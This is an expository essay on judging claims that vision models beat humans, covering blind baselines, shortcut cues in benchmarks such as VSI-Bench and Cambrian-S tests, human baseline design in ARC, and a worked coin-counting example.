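MMStar consists of questions selected to require the image. The untrained model scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two would have looked about the same in an ordinary blind test. Training raised these scores by 5.4 and 13.6 points, respectively. It did not raise the model's score on MMMU, so GPT-4o's success there probably came mostly from prior knowledge.

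The figure for CV-Bench is less certain than the others. The untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those answers the credit a random guess would earn. If they had marked them wrong, the gain would have been 18.4 points. The gain also varied between about 13 and 18 points across repeated runs.

In VSI-Bench, several questions concern the same scene, so the model might have used one answer to work out another. When the researchers kept all the questions about a scene in the same group, the gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Most of what the model learned must therefore apply across scenes.

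Models under evaluation don't normally train on the test answers, so a large gain doesn't show that any of them uses these patterns. But they can learn the same patterns from training data made in the same way. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but came from other scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video (from 36.7% to 57.1%) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9% to 44.7%). Without the second result, the first could be mistaken for a large improvement in spatial understanding.

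Whether a statistical pattern is a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. Some VSI-Bench questions ask for the length of an object, and the dishwashers in these questions average 90.4 centimetres, with a standard deviation of only 3.4. A simple statistical model that had no access to the video scored 61.4% on the size questions, almost entirely by predicting the average size for each kind of object. A person could reasonably do the same with a dishwasher. But if the designers want to test whether a model can measure objects in a video, they need objects whose sizes vary.

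A small gain does not prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, because a stronger language model might find more patterns. As Brown and colleagues also note, no blind model can find a cue that involves the image. This test would miss the local-stability cue in the block towers, since the question never changes.

### Removing the questions a blind model can answer

Researchers can also use the individual scores to help choose which questions to repair or remove. Brown and colleagues propose repeatedly removing a batch of the questions with the highest s(x), retraining the blind model on the rest and recalculating the scores. Each round needs new scores because removing questions changes the patterns among those that remain. The process stops after removing a set number of questions or when no remaining score is above a chosen limit.

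To make the improved version of VSI-Bench that they released, they wrote separate filters by hand for each type of question instead of using this loop. For example, they removed size questions whose answers were close to the average for that object. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions.

On the remaining questions, the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with video, so the advantage of seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When the researchers removed the same share of questions at random, the advantage stayed at 12.4 points on average, so the increase depended on which questions were removed. At the same removal rate, the automatic loop raised the advantage to between 14.1 and 14.7 points when it worked within each question type. A version that removed fewer questions and didn't work within each type left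 the advantage unchanged.

The fall in the blind score is unsurprising because the filters targeted questions a blind model could answer. The larger advantage from video is better evidence that the new set depends more on vision, but that advantage grew by more than 4 points for only two of the seven models tested.

Different methods also flag different questions for removal. The language model flagged 200 questions and the simple statistical model flagged 1,000, but only 68 questions were on both lists. Two random lists of those lengths would share about 39. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but 2% of the easy ones. Scores on the old and new versions are therefore not directly comparable.

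### Trying a much simpler program

*Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) examines two long-video tests that came with Cambrian-S, a model intended to build up an understanding of a space as it processes video. The case shows how a very simple program can reveal what a test requires, although it doesn't involve a model beating humans.

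The first is a recall test. An out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, is edited into four frames of a video lasting between ten minutes and four hours. The object is in a different place each time, for instance on a bed or in a bathtub. The model has to choose the correct order of the four places from four options.

Udandarao and colleagues' program NoSense uses SigLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a phrase. NoSense samples one frame per second and keeps the four that best match the object's name. It then compares those frames with the names of the four places and chooses the option that fits best. It uses the order of the four frames but doesn't track objects, build a map or use a language model.

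NoSense scored 98.3% on the ten-minute videos and about 95% on the two-hour and four-hour ones, so a high score on this test requires no memory of a space beyond four relevant frames. Cambrian-S scored much lower, with 45.0% on ten-minute videos and 40.0% on one-hour videos. Udandarao and colleagues suggest that Cambrian-S may rely on similar matching, since it also keeps selected frames and searches them using the question. The scores can't confirm this, because the NoSense baseline shows only that matching can succeed on the test, not that Cambrian-S uses it.

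The Cambrian-S team accepted the experiment but disputed the conclusion. In their reply, they compared the recall test to hiding a phrase in a long document to test a language model's memory. That test can be useful for language models even though a word processor's search function would find the phrase immediately. They had assumed that a model would not be given the question until after processing the video, whereas NoSense has it from the start, and they admitted their paper had not made this clear.

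Hiding the question until the end would block NoSense in its present form. However, a similar program could store a numerical description of every frame, 14,400 for a four-hour video, and search them once the question arrives, so the rule would also need to limit memory. The makers are right that a poor score can still reveal a weakness in a model, but a high score is good evidence of spatial understanding only if researchers know how the model reached it.

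### Changing what should not matter

The second Cambrian-S test is to count the different objects of some kind, such as chairs, that appear in a long video. Cambrian-S continually predicts the next frame and treats a large prediction error as a sign that the video has moved to a new room. It then counts the objects seen since the previous large error, clears its memory and starts again. At the end, it combines the counts.

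This method works only if the video never returns to a room. Udandarao and colleagues tested it by playing each ten-minute video several times in a row, which adds no new objects, so the correct answer stays the same. If the method correctly counts 10 chairs in a room when the video plays once, it will count 30 when the video plays three times.

Cambrian-S scored 42.0% on the original videos, on a measure that gives partial credit for close answers. Its score fell to 3.6% with two repeats (30 minutes in total) and to 0% with five. Its accuracy did not fall this way on ordinary test videos of the same length, so length can't explain the result. Its counts also grew almost in proportion to the number of repeats, as expected if the method treats each return to a room as a new room.

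This is stronger evidence than the NoSense result because the model's own errors follow a specific wrong rule. Here, the assumption was part of the counting procedure the makers designed, whereas most of the networks in earlier cases learned their shortcuts from training examples. In their reply, the makers acknowledged the limitation. They had deliberately left out repeated scenes because including them would make it much harder to find a good general method, and they said the next version of the test probably needs them.

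Rearranging the answer options is another invariance test. In *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild*, Gu, Xin and colleagues (2026) gave models the same four-option multiple-choice questions with the options in all 24 possible orders. A model that can reliably answer a question should be right in every order, while one that always chooses the first option will be right in 6 of the 24. Option order affected accuracy more in their own benchmark than in the Cambrian-S tests. Their questions were also harder, and a model may be more likely to choose by position when it can't reliably answer the question.

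Passing an invariance test shows only that a model can handle the change it tests. For example, Cambrian-S might pass the option test and still count every chair three times.

### Reversing or removing a cue

In a test with a reversed cue, a model that relies on the cue should do worse than guessing. This makes the result easier to interpret than an ordinary drop in accuracy, but the researcher has to know the cue in advance. Brown and colleagues describe two datasets that take a similar approach to question answering about photographs. VQA-CP makes the common answers in the test data differ from those in the training data. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so a model that ignores the image can't get both right.

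Changing only the wrong answers can sometimes expose a shortcut. In a Raven-style matrix, the solver sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing and chooses the picture that completes the pattern. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, report that the answer choices in RAVEN, a large computer-generated set of these puzzles, were biased. Researchers later corrected the bias in I-RAVEN, which differs from RAVEN only in how it generates the choices. A network called CoPINet had solved RAVEN almost perfectly but did much worse on I-RAVEN. Since the grids come from the same generator, the drop can't be due to harder patterns, though part of it may be due to wrong answers that are more tempting even to a solver who follows the intended rule.

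Researchers can also remove a cue. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) studied videos in which someone hides a ball under a cup and moves the cups around. They found that some recordings in the Perception Test, an existing benchmark, used transparent cups or cups that looked different, so a model could find the ball without following the movement.

Gemini-3-Pro scored 31% on the 65 recordings with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, where guessing would give 33%. Liu and Lee compare this with its score of 80% on the full dataset, but the difference does not measure how much the cups' appearance helped. Their selection also removed recordings without swaps, which are easy even without a shortcut. The 80% also seems to include other tasks. The model got 39 of 107 questions right on a less strict selection from the 189 shell-game recordings,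 so if each recording has one question, it could have scored at most 64% on all 189.

Liu and Lee's own benchmark, VET-Bench, is a cleaner test. Its program draws identical cups or face-down cards and swaps them five times, so no single frame shows which one to follow. Every existing model they tested scored close to chance. Most were almost perfect with no swaps, but accuracy fell sharply after one.

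The researchers then trained Molmo2, a model that can already track objects, to write down the position of the cup or card every half second before answering. It scored 91%, so the videos contain enough information to solve the task. When they trained another model to give only the final answer, it was still guessing after 60 passes through 500 videos, so removing the shortcut was not enough to make the model learn the intended rule.

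### Holding out combinations

A network can fail on a new combination because it relied on a cue or because it can't recombine what it knows, as the colour swap in CLEVR showed. Holding out several combinations can help narrow down the reason.

SYNCR uses three simulators. CLEVRER and Kubric show objects moving and colliding, while in Habitat the camera moves through a building. Ghazanfari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about ordering clips that used only CLEVRER videos, and on other tasks that used Kubric and Habitat. They then tested ordering on Kubric and Habitat videos. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

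| Videos in the ordering test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER (same as in training) | 55.0 | 98.0 |
| Kubric | 35.5 | 95.5 |
| Habitat, walks | 41.5 | 50.5 |
| Habitat, routes | 55.5 | 71.0 |

The model did almost as well with Kubric, so it can't have relied only on some peculiarity of the CLEVRER images. The smaller gains in Habitat suggest that it learned to order clips mainly by the movement of objects. This could be a shortcut if the test is meant to measure a general sense of time. But it is also a sensible way to order the CLEVRER clips, and a model that does it correctly may just lack training with a moving camera.

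Ordering accuracy also rose on real recordings, by 9.0 to 20.5 points across three fine-tuned models and two sets of videos. A cue that existed only in the simulators could not have produced these gains.

### Building the checks into a benchmark

Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) designed *TopoPerception* to rule out both textual and local visual shortcuts. The question and the five answer options never change, so the wording can't reveal the answer. The images are computer-generated patterns in three classes that differ in *topology*, the properties of a shape that stretching or bending doesn't change, such as whether its parts connect and how many holes it has.

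Two of the five options are never right. A model that guesses among all five should score 20%, and one that always chooses the same one of the other three should score 33.3%. On the easiest images, seven models from 2024 and 2025 scored from 12.0% (o3) to 33.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each model also chose the options in nearly the same proportions for all three classes of image, which is better evidence than accuracy alone that the models' answers did not depend on the topology.

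The fixed question excludes shortcuts in the wording, but it is less certain that topology excludes local shortcuts. For an image of black and white pixels, the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes is a topological property, yet a program can calculate it by counting different kinds of two-by-two patches and adding up the results. If the three classes differ in this number, a network could distinguish them without following any shape from end to end. Testing BagNet-33, which reached human accuracy on closed outlines using only small patches, would be a useful check.

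VSI-Super-Wild, a benchmark by Gu and colleagues, addresses the problems in the Cambrian-S tests more directly. It uses 442 unedited videos made from 360-degree recordings in place of joined-up clips and edited objects. In one task, a program is shown four places from a video and must give the order in which they appeared. The researchers turn each view to a different direction so that the program can't solve the task by finding the same frames again.

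Most models were close to chance on this task, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63.8%. It might represent the places in a way that doesn't depend on the direction of view. However, the turned views still overlap with nearby views in the video, so a program that matches parts of images might also do well. Running a version of NoSense would show how much of the score requires more than matching.

### Why a drop alone proves little

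A changed test may simply be harder. To check this, researchers can give both versions to people and compare the changes in accuracy. If a model goes from M₀ to M₁ and people go from H₀ to H₁, the model's extra drop is

(M₀ − M₁) − (H₀ − H₁).

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 70% and people's falls from 90% to 68%. The model lost 25 points and people lost 22, so only 3 points of the model's drop need a separate explanation. By contrast, when Linsley and colleagues moved objects past an obstacle, the networks did much worse and human accuracy hardly changed.

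Even if human scores stay stable, a network may fail because the altered test is unfamiliar. The white outlines, for example, may have been hard for the network only because it was trained on black ones. To separate unfamiliarity from a shortcut, researchers can make a similar change that leaves the suspected cue intact. They can also check whether the errors match the answers the cue would give. The Cambrian-S experiment did both. It used ordinary videos of the same length as a control, and the model's counts grew with each repeat.

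The format of a question can cause failures too. When Liu and Lee showed Gemini-3 models a video without any swaps and asked where the ball was at the end, the models often described swaps that had not happened and gave the wrong answer. When they asked instead where the ball was at the start, accuracy was nearly perfect. The models had seen the ball, so a low score on the first question would be a misleading measure of their ability to see it.

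If a model is already close to guessing, its accuracy has little room to fall. Gu and colleagues report that turning the views reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 26.0% to 24.9% and Cambrian-S's from 26.2% to 25.6%, on a task where guessing would give 25%. Both drops are smaller than the standard errors of the scores. Gu and colleagues interpret them as a sign that models match views instead of representing places, but these models probably could not do the task in either version.

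People's scores also show whether the answers are visible. A simulator can label one object as the fastest even when two speeds look the same on screen. On SYNCR's standard questions, the majority vote of the four students was right 89.5% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 64.5%. The students' accuracy ranged from 100% on ordering clips to 68% on finding the fastest object, so a model's errors on the speed questions are weaker evidence of a defect.

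Changing a test can make it easier. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B found the fastest object 75% of the time with two videos and 91% with three. The three-video version may contain clearer differences in speed or a stronger shortcut cue. If people also did better with three videos, clearer speed differences would be the more likely explanation.

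## What a claim of beating humans can support

When someone claims that a model beats humans, they may mean that it scored higher on a particular test, that it is better at the skill the test was meant to measure, or that it would perform better outside the test. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Higher score on this test | Scores on comparable items, with sampling errors and the conditions under which people took the test |
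| Better grasp of the intended skill | Tests on which the suspected cues no longer give the answer, taken by people as well |
| Better results in use | A trial on the inputs of the actual job, with the cost of each kind of error |

In the closed-outline experiment, ResNet-50 clearly outscored people. But it failed on white lines, which people found no harder than black ones, so its higher score is poor evidence that it learned the concept of "closed" better than people did.

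The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of evidence for an ability: what a model does in tests, what information its internal activity contains, and whether the model uses that information. Its examples are language models, but the block-tower experiments covered all three levels. Researchers tested the networks on hard towers, read local stability from their activity, and found that suppressing that information reduced the errors. Van Duijn and colleagues consider evidence of use the strongest kind. It is also scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's weights.

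### Firestone's argument

A system can know more than its behaviour shows. Firestone gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, which suggests that they expect things to fall but have poor control of their hands. Other differences remain after researchers remove such obstacles. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words but not the grammar, which is better evidence of a real difference than a failure to speak.

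Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to meet the same standard, and describes three ways to make them fairer.

Researchers can give a network a human limitation. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make a network classify it as a dog, though people see no difference. But the network receives exact pixel values, while people look at a screen through imperfect eyes. When researchers searched for changes that would fool networks whose input first passed through a model of the retina, the altered cat photographs looked somewhat like dogs to people too.

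Researchers can also test people under a machine's limitations. Some networks label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but they must choose from a fixed list of labels. People given a similar choice agreed with the networks more often than chance.

A fair test sometimes uses different items for people and networks. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the piece shrinks below a critical size. A network's accuracy also dropped sharply on pieces chosen to suit it, although networks had seemed to decline gradually when researchers used pieces chosen to suit people.

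Firestone uses the same-or-different task as an example of a difference that survives such adjustments. Later successes on the task with a larger pretrained network and with meta-learning weakened that example by showing that size and training had also been constraints.

Firestone wrote mainly about how to interpret machines' failures, but the same argument applies to people's failures when a machine outperforms them. In the closed-outline test, people saw each image for a tenth of a second, so they could miss a gap and still know what a closed line is.

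### Five points to check

Funke and colleagues drew up a checklist for comparing how people and machines see:

1. Isolate the property in question. People and networks differ in many ways at once, so it helps to build a network that differs in just one. BagNet-33, which sees only small patches, came close to this and showed how far local detail could go on the closed outlines.
2. Align the conditions. How long an image stays on the screen matters to a person but has no direct equivalent for a network that processes each image in a single pass.
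3. Don't assume that a method is necessary because it is sufficient. Networks can recognise ImageNet photographs by shape or by texture. A network also reproduced the "rotating snakes" illusion, a still picture that seems to turn, although people need small eye movements or blinks to see it and the network had neither.
4. Test how far a finding extends. Training on restyled pictures helped networks recognise distorted photographs and later proved useful against other common kinds of image damage. Funke and colleagues doubt that it would help against changes designed to fool a network.
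5. Resist human bias. People who watch very simple robots, built to follow a few fixed rules, tend to see fear, aggression or love in their movements. Someone looking at a closed outline can just as easily assume that any successful solver must trace the whole line.

The third point matters most for claims that a model beats people. If designers believe that only one method can solve their test, they will take a high score as proof that the model uses that method. Testing a simple baseline before any large model can show that this belief is wrong.

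### How the human score moves

The ARC puzzles have an unusually well-documented human baseline. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people recruited through Mechanical Turk across all 800 public puzzles of the original benchmark. Each person received $10, plus $1 if they had solved a randomly selected puzzle and described their solution adequately. After a tutorial and a short quiz, most participants were given five puzzles, with three attempts at each. They learned after every attempt whether it was right and had no time limit for a puzzle. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

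| | Training puzzles | Evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average, one attempt | 59.9 | 47.8 |
| Average, two attempts | 72.6 | 60.2 |
| Average, three attempts | 76.2 | 64.2 |
| Solved by at least one person in three attempts | 98.8 | 98.8 |

A model that solved 62% of the evaluation puzzles would beat the average person given two attempts per puzzle, but not the average person given three. The bottom row is closer to a team score, since about ten people tried each puzzle. An earlier estimate of 83.8% came from only 40 of the training puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* gives 76% for ARC-AGI-1, which matches the three-attempt average on the easier training puzzles, so it isn't a suitable baseline for a model's score on the evaluation puzzles.

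The average also conceals large differences between people. About a third of the participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, while 16.7% solved none.

The human score depends partly on which recruits finish the test. Of the 946 people who began the evaluation puzzles, 242 left incomplete data. The three-attempt average would be 55.9% if all the missing answers had been wrong and 68.9% if they had all been right. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic, but the range is wide enough to reverse a close comparison between humans and a model.

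The researchers didn't vary pay, time limits or practice, so their results can't show how much each affects scores. A two-minute limit would probably have lowered scores, since people spent an average of 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on the evaluation puzzles. Most of the payment didn't depend on solving anything, so people had little financial reason to persist with a hard puzzle. Letting people try again after telling them their first attempt was wrong added more than 12 points.

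Long sessions also affect humans and algorithms differently. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without getting tired.

Combining several people's answers also changes the human score. In CLEVR, the human score of 92.6% was the accuracy of a majority vote among three workers. If their errors were independent, each worker was right about 83% of the time. Hard questions tend to be hard for everyone, so individual accuracy was probably between 83% and 92.6%. The relation network's lead over one typical worker could therefore be much larger than the reported 2.9 points. Voting can also lower the score: people were right about only 38% of the stable block towers in one experiment, and if their errors were independent, a majority vote among three would reduce that to 32%.

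### Thousands of training images against a handful

PhysNet trained on about 168,000 simulated towers, while the people it was compared with practised on 50. As Funke and colleagues note, people also bring a lifetime of experience. But the network's training is much closer to the test, because handling objects doesn't teach anyone how far a particular program shifts its blocks or how long it makes its distractors.

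A claim about the score alone only needs to state how much training each side had, but a claim about learning ability has to treat the number of examples as part of the result. LeNet's lead over people on block towers shrank from about 25 points to 3 when the network had only 1,000 training images. Plotting accuracy against the number of examples, for people as well as networks, would show how well each performs and how much training it needs to get there.

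Giving people more practice would reduce the imbalance, but only for cues they can notice. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, people could not use some cues even with help, and they might not match a network that uses such a cue easily, even with as much practice as is feasible. A test of the intended skill therefore also has to remove the cue.

The imbalance can also favour people. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes a comparison on sentences with deeply nested clauses, in which people had instructions, training and feedback while language models had none. The models did worse, but when another researcher added a few examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better.

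### Human-level and human-like

A model can match human accuracy while making quite different mistakes. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls a system "human-level" if it matches or exceeds people's accuracy, and "human-like" if its errors, its uncertainty and the spread of its answers resemble theirs. A model needs only to be human-level to beat people. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) treats agreement on which individual images are easy or hard as a much stricter test than equal accuracy.

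Ying and colleagues also checked whether existing benchmarks reflect what people think. They took 30 items from each of nine text benchmarks on topics such as irony, social situations and moral judgement, and asked 117 people to rate the possible answers on a sliding scale. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On one task, judging whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. One remark labelled "unsupportive" received an average rating of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. A model that scored 95% on such a test would mainly be better than people at matching the official labels.

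They recommend that benchmark designers measure models against the answers of actual people, in samples large enough for the results to replicate. Designers should keep the full range of answers instead of reducing it to a majority vote, and record how strongly each person holds a view. They should base the test on a theory of the ability that specifies its parts and the behaviour each predicts. The tasks should be rich enough to draw out the thinking people do in real situations.

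Ying and colleagues say this advice may not apply in the same way to benchmarks that aim for superhuman performance or compare models with the best human performers. Wrong labels are also less of a problem in synthetic vision benchmarks, but asking people how confident they are would help identify items where the right answer depends on a difference people can't see.

Dividing an ability into parts, as advised, is useful for current models too. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgements about scenes with motion. On its real scenes, GPT-6 Astra led people by 7.0 points on questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and by 14.3 points on questions that depend on a distance threshold. A test with more threshold questions would have given it a larger overall lead. These gaps are approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. In *HumanSightBench*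 (2026), the same model ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but it trailed another model on colour perception, and no model solved more than half of the counting items.

### Is the human standard a bias?

Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue that researchers often judge language models by human standards without justifying the choice. They describe two errors. One is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because it failed, when something else may have caused the failure. The other is to dismiss a successful method because people would use a different one.

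A model might fail a test despite having the ability it measures, among other reasons because the format demands an unrelated skill or because the model doesn't have enough computation to reach the answer. For instance, language models did worse on letter puzzles when researchers rearranged the alphabet, perhaps because the models then had to count positions, which they did poorly without a programming tool. We can test such explanations by supplying the missing help, as Beger and colleagues did when they gave o3 access to Python for puzzles shown as pictures. Its accuracy rose, so the picture format had hidden some of its ability.

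A network can also contain a sound method that another process overrides, so even errors that follow a cue don't rule out hidden ability. FiLM's errors with cyan cubes were partly of this kind. But a possible hidden ability can't support a claim of superior skill until someone brings it out and compares it with what people can do.

Their point about unfamiliar methods is persuasive. They imagine a model that adds numbers correctly by a method no person uses, and argue that it can add if the method works in general. A stored list of sums wouldn't count, because it fails on new ones. By the same standard, the location rule for stars and moons is a shortcut because it fails when the shapes move, and it would still be one if every person used it. An unintended rule that still works after such changes can be valid, like o3's method for extracting a repeating pattern.

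A claim about performance "in general" still needs a limit. The size rule for the ball and the camera may count as competence at judging depth, depending on whether the claim covers scenes where those objects' real sizes vary.

People take shortcuts as well. On FlowBench, they correctly answered 84% of questions whose answer stayed the same after the movement and 68.5% of those whose answer changed. When they got a depth-order question wrong after its answer had changed, they always gave the answer that was right before the movement. If these questions had only two possible answers, any wrong answer had to be the earlier one, so the drop in accuracy is better evidence that some people didn't account for the movement.

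*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", comparing machines with an exaggerated idea of what people can do. This warning is a good reason to test people on the changed items, as researchers did with the white outlines and the moved objects, instead of assuming that people will succeed, though it doesn't make the machine's shortcut any more reliable.

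A shortcut can be harmless if the cue remains reliable where people will use the model and the answer adds something to what they already know. A model that recognises dishwashers and assumes a standard width, for example, may be accurate enough for planning a kitchen. *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* describes a skin-cancer classifier that used the presence of a ruler in a photograph as an important cue, because pictures of harmless growths less often included one. If doctors measure the growths that already worry them, the cue may hold in the clinic and the classifier may score well there, but its answers would still partly reflect what the doctors already suspected.

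### Right once or right every time

A model that usually gives the right answer may still be unreliable in practice. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but on average they answered every variant correctly on every repeat in 85.8% of the families.

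A model passes a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, from four tries at each of four variants. If a model made errors independently 3% of the time, it would pass only about 61% of families. The models passed roughly 86%, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. In the roughly 14% that they failed, about one answer in five was wrong.

These models got every question right at least once in four tries, so their failures look more like unreliability than a complete lack of ability. That unreliability is still a problem for anyone who needs the right answer every time. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models tested, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

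The results aren't a fair comparison with people, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and kept only those that people find easy. This selection is useful for finding weaknesses, but it favours people just as a benchmark with a convenient cue favours networks. A fair comparison would also hold people to the same standard of consistency. Someone who randomly slipped on 3% of questions would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time.

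### Reading "model 95%, humans 90%"

Suppose a paper reports that a network beat humans at judging which of two computer-drawn piles has more coins. The researchers trained the network on 50,000 such images and tested it on 1,000 new ones. Twenty online workers judged 50 images each, with two seconds per image.

If the workers' individual scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% confidence interval for the network's 5-point lead runs from about 1 to 9 points. The lead is then larger than chance would explain, which supports the claim that the network scored higher under these conditions. If the researchers had tested it on only 100 images, the interval would include zero, and even that claim would be doubtful.

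The claim also depends on the conditions people worked under, such as time limits. If similar workers score 97% when given ten seconds per image, the result shows only that the model beats people under time pressure. If they score 91%, time pressure explains little of the gap, and the images are the next place to look for an explanation.

More coins usually cover more of the picture, so a useful check is how well a simple program scores when it measures only the area of each pile. If it scores 55%, area alone can't explain the network's 95%, though another cue might. If it scores 94%, a network could come within a point of the reported score without comparing the numbers of coins.

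To find out whether the network relies on area, the researchers have to vary the sizes of the coins so that the pile with the larger total area often has fewer coins. If the network's accuracy stays near 95%, it isn't relying on area, and the evidence that it has the intended skill is stronger. Suppose instead that it gets 99.15% of matched items right, where the pile with the larger area also has more coins, and 30% of conflict items, where that pile has fewer. People get 91.3% and 70%. The network does worse than guessing on the conflict items, so it is probably following area. People seem to use area too, but less. The table shows the resulting accuracy for different shares of matched items.

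| Images | Matched items | Network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 94% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Balanced test | 50% | 64.6% | 80.6% |
| Trays with one kind of coin | 99% | 98.5% | 91.1% |
| Trays with mixed coins | 60% | 71.5% | 82.8% |

On the balanced test, people lead by 16 points. The network's score fell by 30.4 points and people's fell by 9.4, so the network lost 21 points more than people did. Its original score is still valid, but it no longer supports the claim that the network is better than people at comparing numbers.

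The network could be the better choice for trays that hold only one kind of coin, even though it tracks number itself less well than people do, but people would do better with mixed coins. Both predictions assume that accuracy on drawings carries over to photographs, which it often doesn't, as PhysNet's results on real towers showed. Before replacing its clerks with the network, a bank should photograph its own trays, have both judge the same pictures under working conditions, and estimate what each mistake would cost.
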